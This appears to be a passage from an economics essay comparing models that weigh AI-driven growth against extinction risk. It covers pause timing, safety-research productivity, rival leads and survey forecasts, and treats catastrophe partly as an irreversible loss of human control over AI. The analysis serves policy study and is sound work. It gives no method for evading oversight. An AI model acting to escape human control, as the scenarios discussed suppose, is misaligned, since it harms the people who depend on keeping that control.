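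The simulation starts with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, which peaks about 25 years from now. In it, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points, and by the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years would lower it by almost as much. If a ten-year pause also cut a separate 10 percent risk from AI to 9 percent, humanity's chance of survival would be about the same as without the pause. Any larger cut would make pausing safer.

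The benefits of speed also arrive late. A society that permanently stopped advancing would face a total risk of about 2.5 percent over the next 25 years, compared with 3.2 percent on the growth path. It would still have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century. The case for speed as a safety measure is therefore strongest for people who care about the very long run.

### Where that argument fails

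Humanity survives in this model only if η is above 1, so that utility has an upper bound. If η is 1 or less, people always have good reason to consume more, and the hazard never falls fast enough. Catastrophe is then certain however fast the economy grows, and if η is below 1, faster growth can bring it sooner.

β must also exceed α. Otherwise a society could devote all its growth to safety, keep its consumption constant, and still face a rising hazard.

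The result also requires every relevant technology to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety tools improve on a fixed timetable, dividing danger by the square of time. If dangerous technology grows with the square root of time, the total danger is finite. If acceleration makes it grow with time to the power 1.5, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Accelerating AI while laws and safety research keep their old pace is closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration.

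Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume good policy, set by a planner who weighs everyone's safety against everyone's consumption. AI companies have little incentive to do this. The planner gives up nothing for safety until the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, a feature they concede is unappealing. A different assumption about the first dollars of spending removes this feature without changing the long-run results.

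The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, in which consumption was the source of the danger. According to a summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, he argued that the most worrying risks probably come from technology, so richer people's willingness to consume less might not reduce them. The 2024 model partly answers this objection by making danger rise directly with technology. It still assumes that sacrificing consumption increases safety, which is as uncertain here as in Jones's spending model.

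Step risk weakens the case further. If each advance carries a fixed risk, speeding up changes only when that risk is taken. But if step risk per year rises more than in proportion to speed, going faster increases the total. In the ten-level example, if yearly step risk rises with the square of the pace, halving the speed cuts total step risk from 5 to 2.5 percent. The safest pace is then one level every 19 months, with an overall risk of 6.3 percent.

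In a version dated December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high. People have to choose between consumption and safety only above that rate. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, they add that step risk can make this rate finite, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This rules out permanent stagnation as the safest policy, but it doesn't show that AI should move faster than it does now. A safest rate of 3 percent, for example, would be positive but far below the 10 percent growth in Jones's examples.

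### Slowing down to learn

Delay can also give society time to find out how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study a technology that raises productivity but might turn out to be harmful. Some of the harm would be irreversible, because not every business that has adopted the technology can switch back. In their model, the longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it becomes that the technology is safe, so the best policy is to adopt it slowly at first and then faster. If the possible harm grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

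Joshua Gans (2025) showed that this conclusion depends on how people learn about harms. If they can discover harms only through use, they learn nothing by waiting, and faster adoption can be better, especially when they can reverse it.

A made-up example shows the difference. A technology would add 10 a year to income for ten years if harmless, but it has a 20 percent chance of being harmful and subtracting 30 a year instead. Society can learn whether it is harmful after one year. The table gives the expected total gain.

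| Policy | Irreversible, time reveals the harm | Irreversible, only use reveals it | Reversible, only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 20 | 20 | 74 |
| Wait a year, then adopt unless it is known to be harmful | 72 | 18 | 66 |
| Adopt in a tenth of the economy for a year, then decide | 67 | 67 | 72 |

The small trial is best in the middle column and nearly best in the others, so it suits a government that doesn't know which column applies. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) study that kind of ignorance in *Technology Speed Limits*. According to Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, they find that a speed limit that adapts over time gives the best worst-case guarantee.

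Trials are much less useful against extinction, because nobody survives to learn from a failure, and survival is weak evidence of safety. Suppose people think an AI is equally likely to pose no extinction risk or a risk of 1 percent a year. After ten years without extinction, they should still think there is a 47.5 percent chance that it is dangerous. They would have to learn from tests and smaller accidents instead, or use the time for research that makes AI safer.

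### Learning first, then catching up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how delay allows more safety research. In the model, a leading AI company's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 45 percent of that power to serve customers, 50 percent to make its AI more capable and 5 percent for safety research. The model covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed.

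The monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S),

where S is accumulated safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the danger from the current model and from every later one.

A government might promise to keep the hazard below 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three leading companies, and to let no milestone arrive more than 12 months late. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows.

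The main inputs are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent if outside assessors enforce a limit on risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause and works backward to calculate how productive safety research would have to be. At the usual 5 percent share of computing power, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Gan calls this the fitted productivity and says the scenario's numbers are not estimates.

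Without safety research, the danger from merely having the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The two promises allow 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value.

That minimum leaves no computing power for building better models. Gan's practical strategy is to learn first and then replay the original development:

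1. For 12 months the company puts all its computing power into safety research, and its models don't improve.
2. By then its computing power has quadrupled. The research that used to take half of it now takes an eighth.
3. The company follows its original development path exactly one year late and puts the other seven eighths into safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

With this strategy, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted value. If productivity is higher, it can spend less time learning and keep serving some customers.

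| Strategy | Safety productivity | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Fitted | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Learn for 12 months, all spare computing to safety | 69% of fitted | 13% | 100% | 8% |
| The same | Fitted | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| Cheapest version that keeps both promises | Fitted | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

In the version with the smallest loss, the company learns for 7.5 months and then gives 39 percent of its computing power to customers. The five-year losses are small because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value comes in the later years. Gan reports services and risk side by side and doesn't convert one into the other, so the 13 percent isn't a measure of willingness to pay and doesn't show whether the trade is worthwhile.

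The monthly ceiling limits total risk less than it seems to. A hazard just below the ceiling for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the strategy, the total risk is 8 percent because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

### When a month of delay is worth most

For a short pause after which development resumes as before, Gan measures the value of a month as

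(share of later danger removed by a month's research) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of standing still).

At the start, with danger measured as cumulative hazard, this value is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It is positive because the current model is still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. It turns negative at month 15.9 of the 18. Near the end, keeping the current model for a month would carry a risk of more than 40 percent, and little danger remains that new knowledge could prevent.

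Early safety research helps only if its lessons still apply to later models. If half of all safety knowledge became useless by the end of development, safety research would have to be more productive than the fitted value for the strategy to keep both promises. If the productivity of safety research also tripled as models improved, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then would leave a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start.

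Slowing down can be harmful if safety research achieves nothing. Gan tests a rule that reserves 25 percent of computing power for safety and cuts capability research to 7.7 percent, which stretches development from 18 to 30 months. When safety research is useless, the rule raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, for the same reason that halving the speed raised it in the ten-level example.

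Gan's strategy is less sensitive to the 75 percent figure. A lower full-speed risk reduces the hazard and the matching ceiling together, and the productivity needed stays the same. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, the strategy that leaves 8 percent in Gan's scenario would leave about 0.6 percent. Customers would lose the same amount of services for a much smaller reduction in risk. They would lose more if takeoff were slower, because they would wait longer. If development took 36 months at full speed, they would lose 43 percent of five-year services under the strategy.

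### When delay costs lives

Customers can wait out a year without AI services, but people who are dying may not live that long. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only the interests of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and disease.

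In his simplest comparison, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If p is the risk of extinction from launching it at once, doing so raises average life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so people should accept any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

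The 97 percent applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, 3% time preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | none |
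| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 15.8 years |

Waiting makes sense as long as another year of research lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year, adjusted for the chance that a launch would succeed. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the time to launch is when it falls to about 19 percent. Time preference lengthens the delays in the table because extra centuries of life count for less.

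Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant rate that gives a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With a rate of 0.8 percent, the optimal time to launch under the same formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the right rate for a longer delay is between 0.8 and 2.5 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, that still means waiting several years instead of eight months.

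Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Binder's model compares the background danger to humanity with the one-time risk from superintelligence. If waiting carries a 0.1 percent annual risk of human extinction, and individual deaths and lost income don't count, society should wait until the risk from AI is just under 1 percent. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months under Bostrom's rule. Both rules balance safety progress against the danger of waiting in the same way, but that danger is the death of individuals in Bostrom's rule and the extinction of humanity in Binder's.

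Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and says that the best overall timing would have to account for them. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favoring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper does favor speed for people now alive in many cases, but it recommends long waits when the risk is high and research is reducing it.

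Bostrom also recommends building the AI system quickly and then pausing before using it widely, because he expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent and 1.3 years if it starts at 20 percent. If ordinary death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent would be 6.3 years instead of 1.3.

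Gan's scenario points to an early pause because its most capable AI system is very dangerous to keep, even if nobody develops it further. Bostrom's late pause carries no such danger, except in a variant where near-finished AI raises the risk of death and the best pauses become shorter. A late pause therefore makes sense only if a company can keep and study an advanced system without losing control of it or letting someone steal it.

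### How much delay rivals allow

The 12-month deadline in Gan's model represents competition from a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest competitor, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan applies the deadline to every milestone because a rival could overtake the leader at any point.

Gan's formulas show how much a longer lead is worth when the ceiling and the other inputs stay the same. Productivity is relative to the fitted value.

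| Delay allowed | Lowest productivity at which any policy could work | Productivity needed to learn first and replay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1.47 |
| 4 months | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| 8 months | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 12 months | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 24 months | 0.41 | 0.48 |

The strategy fails with a four-month lead even at the fitted productivity, but works with a two-year lead even if safety research is half as productive. A longer lead can therefore make up for less productive safety research, and a government that is unsure how well such research works has more reason to protect its lead.

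Past the deadline, further delay may not improve safety, because the rival makes the same advances and humanity faces the rival's step risk instead of the leader's. If the rival does less safety research, the total risk could be higher than if the leader had gone faster. But if every competitor reasons this way, they end up in the prisoner's dilemma that Jones describes. Gan's model can't show this dilemma because it treats the rival's speed as fixed.

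Sharing safety research could make a rival's AI less dangerous, and one of the AI Futures Project's proposals would require companies to publish it. Binder warns that sharing may not always help. People who care only about themselves accept larger risks than would be best for humanity, and safer methods might lead them to go ahead when they would otherwise have waited.

An agreement between rivals would extend the deadline for both, but its effect on risk also depends on how fast they develop AI after it ends. In Gan's scenario, a company that pauses for the first 12 months and then returns to its usual share of research finishes only 5.2 months late, because its computing power kept growing during the pause. If step risk depends only on how far AI advances, pausing this way lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even when safety research achieves nothing, since the company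 spends less time with its most dangerous models. If rapid advances are more dangerous than gradual ones, catching up could cancel that reduction. The AI Futures Project warns that computing power left idle under an agreement could cause a very fast takeoff afterward, so a treaty may need to limit the pace of development after a pause as well as during it.

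## What share of AI growth the models would give up

The models in the earlier sections assume different growth rates, discount rates and kinds of disaster, so nobody can compare their answers directly. The arithmetic in this section puts them on one set of inputs, and its results don't come from any of the papers. Consumption per person is 1 today and 10 once AI has arrived. A year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today, as in Jones's calibration, and the dead have a utility of zero. Utility is then

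u = 6 + ln c if η = 1, and u = 7 − 1/c if η = 2.

### Removing a risk when people are ten times richer

Suppose AI brings the tenfold rise together with a one-time extinction risk p. People would pay to remove the risk until the safe life they could still afford was no better than the risky one. If x is the amount they give up every year,

u(10 − x) = (1 − p) × u(10).

At η = 1, u(10) is 8.30, so a 1 percent risk lowers expected utility by 0.083, as much as giving up 8 percent of consumption would. At η = 2, u(10) is 6.9 and the risk lowers expected utility by 0.069, but people would have to give up 41 percent of their consumption to lose that much. AI supplied 9 of the 10 units of consumption, so giving up these amounts means giving up 9 and 45 percent of the gain from AI.

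| Extinction risk removed | Share of the gain given up, η = 1 | Consumption left | Share of the gain given up, η = 2 | Consumption left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9.2 | 45% | 5.9 |
| 5% | 38% | 6.6 | 86% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 63% | 4.4 | 97% | 1.3 |
| 13% | 73% | 3.4 | all | 1 |
| 28% | all | 1 | more than all | below 1 |

The two values of η give such different results because η determines how much consumption is worth to the rich. In the tenfold economy, a year of life is worth 8.3 years of consumption at η = 1 and 69 years at η = 2. At those rates, a 1 percent risk is equivalent to losing 8.3 or 69 percent of consumption. People would pay less than 69 percent because paying makes them poorer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the slides for an October 2025 talk, Jones (2025) explains the η = 2 result by remarking that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

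People would be better off with today's consumption and no AI if the risk exceeded 28 percent (η = 1) or 13 percent (η = 2). Those limits are too high, because the economy would have grown without AI. At 10 percent growth, consumption takes 23 years to rise tenfold. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would have raised it to 1.6 times today's level in that time. If AI is compared with that higher level, the limits fall to 22 and 8 percent.

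The share also depends on other inputs, though less than on η. If a year of life is worth 3 today, which corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $5 million, removing a 1 percent risk is worth 6 percent of the gain at η = 1 and 31 percent at η = 2. If a year of life is worth 9, the shares rise to 12 and 55 percent. With η = 3 and a year of life worth 6, people would give up 81 percent of the gain to remove the risk.

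These figures are for removing the whole risk. Halving a 1 percent risk is worth 4.5 percent of the gain at η = 1 and 29 percent at η = 2.

### What a year of delay costs

Society can also trade growth for safety by delaying AI. Suppose AI is about to raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and society postpones the jump by one year. It misses 8 percentage points of growth, and consumption in every later year is lower by 1 − e^(−0.08), or 7.7 percent. At today's value of life, permanently losing 7.7 percent of consumption is as bad as an extinction risk of 7.7/6, or about 1.3 percent. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by more than about 1.3 percentage points.

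The loss stays at 7.7 percent of consumption permanently. The common objection that compounding makes it enormous relies on the absolute gap, which does grow forever. That gap is 0.77 units when consumption would have been 10, and 7.7 units when it would have been 100. The society that waited a year follows the same path about ten months behind, rather than a full year, because it still grew by 2 percent during that year.

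The welfare loss from the gap doesn't grow either. At η = 1, losing 7.7 percent of consumption reduces utility by 0.08 units a year, however rich people are. At η = 2, the loss halves each time consumption doubles. With the net discount rate of 2 percent from Jones's adoption model, the total loss over all future time is about 4 units at η = 1 and 0.65 units at η = 2. A year of life at today's standard is worth 6 units, so for each person the delay is equivalent to losing eight months of present life at η = 1, or six weeks at η = 2.

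Extinction would destroy about 550 units at η = 1 and 342 at η = 2. Comparing the loss from delay with these totals puts the break-even below 1.3 points, because survival is worth more to people who expect to become rich.

| How the cost is measured | Cut in risk that pays for a year's delay, η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At today's consumption | 1.3 points | 1.4 points |
| At ten times today's consumption | 0.96 points | 0.12 points |
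| Over all future years, discounted at 2% | 0.73 points | 0.19 points |

Without discounting, the cost and the value of survival at η = 1 would both add up without limit, but the value of survival would add up faster.

If safety rules held growth at 9 percent instead of 10 forever, the proportional loss of income would grow every year. At η = 1, the rules would be worth accepting only if they cut extinction risk by at least 4.8 percentage points, more than six times the cut needed to justify a one-year delay. At η = 2, a cut of 0.22 points would be enough, only slightly more than the delay requires, because by the time the loss is large, people are so rich that it matters little to them. Someone with η near 1 should therefore much prefer a temporary pause to a rule that slows growth forever.

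The break-even figures leave out two effects of waiting. If the danger comes at launch, a one-year delay gives everyone another year of life before they face it. With a 5 percent risk and η = 2, this roughly halves the cut in risk needed to justify the delay. The second effect favors launching sooner, because people die every year of diseases that AI might have cured.

### Current estimates of the risk

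The 5 and 10 percent medians come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, explains in its *FAQ* that every respondent who finished answered two kinds of question about outcomes like extinction. The median was 5 percent for three of the four exact wordings and 10 percent for the other. One oddly phrased question is therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but this consistency doesn't show that the respondents are good forecasters of an event without precedent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics think a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination and lost privacy.

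A newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years, under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The figures below are the median expert's estimates.

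| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Killing a tenth of humanity is far from extinction, so these numbers can't go straight into the formulas, but they can be used to bound the average person's risk of dying. A 10 percent chance of an event that kills at least a tenth of people gives the average person a 1 to 10 percent chance of dying in it. For slow progress, the range is 0.2 to 2 percent. Reasonable low, middle and high values for the calculation are therefore 0.2, 1 and 10 percent.

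The same experts put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 percent in the slow one. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to act before AI could kill so many people.

### Current estimates of growth

Forecasters expect much less growth than the 10 percent in Jones's examples. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters," people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median economist expected US growth of 2.5 percent a year around 2050. Under rapid AI progress, to which economists gave a 14 percent chance on average, the median forecast rose only to 3.5 percent, with a range of 1 to 7 percent.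 AI specialists forecast 5.3 percent. The experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would exist.

In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected rich economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance that they would grow by 10 percent or more.

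In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify Jones's idea that weak links hold the economy back. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, and by this logic an infinite supply of it would make the country only 2 percent richer. In their main simulation, automation raises output 4 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 19 percent above it in 2060. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from Jones's latest journal article, in which Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast.

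The simulation is a first draft, and Jones and Tonetti warn that their numbers will change. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly past tasks became automated. Jones's slides from February 2026 still had the 19 percent figure, but the May slides had 15 percent. The May slides also include a simulation in which every automated task improves as fast as computer chips have. In that simulation, growth reaches 13 percent, and income rises to 23.5 times its old trend by 2060 at the latest.

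Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post, calls even that too slow and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The difference is almost entirely about when robots will be able to do physical work. The blogger expects machines to match a typical person at general physical work around 2030, while Jones's slower simulation implies the 2040s or later. The blogger argues that once people are no longer the weak links, shortages of things like energy will limit growth instead. The main evidence is how quickly AI has improved on mental tasks, and extending that to physical work is a guess.

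The next table uses these growth rates in Jones's adoption model, where growth is 2 percent without AI. The calculations assume that consumption per person starts growing at each rate immediately and continues forever, which makes AI look better than the forecasts do.

| Growth with AI | Who expects it | Highest acceptable extinction risk, η = 1 | η = 2 | Cut in risk that pays for a year's delay, η = 1 | η = 2 |
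|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | Median economist, rapid AI | 10% | 2.1% | 0.19 points | 0.08 points |
| 5% | Median expert, rapid AI | 18% | 3.2% | 0.35 points | 0.13 points |
| 10% | Jones's example | 36% | 4.9% | 0.73 points | 0.19 points |
| 13% | Jones's fast simulation | 44% | 5.3% | 0.88 points | 0.21 points |
| 30% | Bayesian Investor | 67% | 6.3% | 1.3 points | 0.25 points |

The debate about weak links matters a great deal at η = 1 but little at η = 2, where raising growth from 5 to 30 percent only doubles the acceptable risk.

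Taken together, the experts' median forecasts of risk and growth can support either accepting or rejecting rapid progress, depending on η. In these forecasts, rapid progress raises the chance of a great catastrophe from 2 to 10 percent and brings 5 percent growth. If growth would otherwise be 2 percent, then at η = 2 rapid progress is not worth the risk when the average catastrophe of this kind would kill more than about 40 percent of humanity. At η = 1 it is worth the risk even if every such catastrophe killed everyone.

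### Low and high values

The table applies the common calculation to three cases, in which AI multiplies consumption by 1.19, 10 or 23.5 compared with a world without it. The lowest and highest multiples come from the simulations by Jones and Tonetti. Each cell gives the share of the gain worth giving up, first at η = 1 and then at η = 2.

| Consumption with AI | To remove a 0.2% risk | To remove a 1% risk | To remove a 10% risk | Risk that makes all the gain worth giving up |
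|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 times | 8% / 9% | 38% / 43% | more than all / more than all | 2.8% / 2.6% |
| 10 times | 2% / 13% | 9% / 45% | 63% / 97% | 28% / 13% |
| 23.5 times | 2% / 26% | 9% / 65% | 63% / 98% | 35% / 14% |

Whether to accept AI depends on η only if AI would make people much richer. If it makes them only 19 percent richer, removing a 1 percent risk is worth roughly 6 or 7 percent of consumption at either value of η, which is a large part of the gain. An expert who expects modest growth and a 5 percent extinction risk should therefore reject AI whatever they think about η, unless it brings other benefits.

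The table treats the size of the gain and the size of the risk as independent, but they may be linked, because an AI too weak to speed up growth may also be too weak to kill everyone. Jones made this point in 2023, and the expert forecasts are consistent with it. The cells that combine a small gain with a 10 percent risk could still be realistic if causing harm takes less ability than speeding up growth, as Jones argues.

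### What each model counts

Even with common inputs, the models calculate different things, because their assumptions vary about what a disaster destroys and how society pays to avoid it.

| Model | What the disaster destroys | How society pays | What drives the answer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | Consumption, down to a floor | Consumption today | How slowly the worst outcomes become rarer, and the value of survival | Any benefit from the source of the danger |
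| Martin and Pindyck, 2015 | A share of consumption, repeatedly | A permanent tax | η and the other catastrophes | Extinction |
| Martin and Pindyck, 2020 | Some people's lives | A permanent tax | The value of a statistical life | The extra loss if everyone dies |
| Jones on accepting AI | Everyone's life | AI's growth | η and longer lives | Ways to make AI safer |
| Jones on safety spending | Everyone's life | A share of income until the danger arrives | How much risk a dollar removes | Slower growth, and other countries |
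| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Humanity's whole future | A rising share of consumption | Whether safety spending can outpace new dangers | Companies and governments that choose badly |
| Gan | Human control over AI | Delay and lost AI services | The productivity of safety research | A price for the risk, and the rival's choices |
| Bostrom | The remaining lives of people now alive | Deaths while waiting | How fast research lowers the risk | Future generations |

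Only Bostrom's model and Jones's model of accepting AI weigh the gains from AI directly against the risk of extinction. The delay figures above can also be used to judge Gan's strategy, in which a one-year delay spent on safety research cuts a 75 percent risk to 8 percent. If the full-speed risk were 1 percent, the same research would cut it to about 0.06 percent. That reduction of 0.94 percentage points would justify a year's delay at either value of η when AI brings 10 percent growth. This result depends on research being about as productive as Gan assumes.

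Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that a goal consisting only of consumption, utility or survival captures little of what makes a life good once machines do most of the work, such as health, close relationships, meaning and control over one's own life. This criticism applies to all the models, but Ruan deliberately gives no formula, so it can't change their numbers. It applies to gains as well as losses. If people became ten times richer but lost work they valued, the models would count only the money.

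Even with rapid AI progress, the forecasters expected average life satisfaction, now 5.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, to reach only 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040. If they are right, extra wealth adds little to well-being, as the ceiling on utility at η = 2 also implies. This evidence is weak, though, because people may judge their lives by comparison with their neighbors and give the same score however much everyone's life improves.

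### The case for speed

For someone who thinks the extinction risk is 0.2 percent, sets η near 1 and expects 10 percent growth, removing the whole risk is worth 2 percent of the gain from AI. A small safety budget is sensible on these assumptions, but a one-year pause cannot be worthwhile, because it would have to remove a risk of 0.73 percent to break even and there is only 0.2 percent to remove.

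Trammell argued that new products can keep raising the value of wealth, which would make a low η easier to defend. Jones found that longer lives strengthen the case for AI even for people with a high η. About 0.8 percent of humanity dies each year. If AI were about to end most of those deaths, a year's delay would lose up to another 0.8 percentage points on top of the lost growth. The delay would then have to cut extinction risk by about 1.5 points at η = 1 and 1 point at η = 2, which is at least all of a 1 percent risk.

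That argument holds only if AI cures aging, or comes close, and does so soon. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect less. They forecast that rapid AI progress would lower yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 from 1.65 million to 500,000. Losing one year of that benefit would mean over a million more deaths, as many as the expected deaths from an extinction risk of about 1 in 7,000. The experts also expect American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. If that gain came at once, it would be close to the 10 percent cut in death rates that doubled the acceptable risk in Jones's model, but most people now alive won't live to see it.

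The remaining argument for speed is that delay would achieve nothing if a rival continued and the research proved useless. A country that paused would then give up 7.7 percent of its future consumption without becoming any safer.

### The case for giving growth up

Now take someone who accepts the 10 percent risk, sets η at 2 and also expects 10 percent growth. Removing the risk is worth 97 percent of the gain, so a program that left people 30 percent richer than today and safe would be better than a tenfold rise in income with the danger. Very little evidence that waiting helps would be enough to justify a pause:

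| Extinction risk without delay | Share of the risk a year's delay must remove, η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | more than all | 96% |
| 1% | 72% | 19% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% |

In Gan's scenario, one month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of the danger from later models, more than a full year of research must remove to justify the delay in the bottom row. Even if research were a tenth as productive, a year of it would justify the delay at either value of η. Weak links strengthen the case for delay because they slow growth, so less is lost by waiting. With 5 percent growth, a year's delay at η = 2 is only as harmful as a risk of 0.13 percent.

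On these views, if the risk is 10 percent and no research can lower it, then at η = 2 people are better off without this AI and should refuse it if they can. The claim that delay achieves nothing supports going ahead only if someone else will build the system anyway. In that case, the most valuable thing to buy is an agreement with the rival, and these calculations imply that both countries should be willing to pay a great deal for one.

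Many people hold views between these, with a risk near 1 percent and no settled opinion about η. Suppose a year's delay would halve that risk, removing 0.5 percentage points. The loss from waiting is equivalent to a 0.73-point drop in the chance of survival at η = 1 and a 0.19-point drop at η = 2, so the delay is worthwhile at η = 2 but not at η = 1. Someone who gives the two values equal chances, and measures the loss in these units, should accept the delay if it removes at least 0.46 points of risk, which halving the risk narrowly does.
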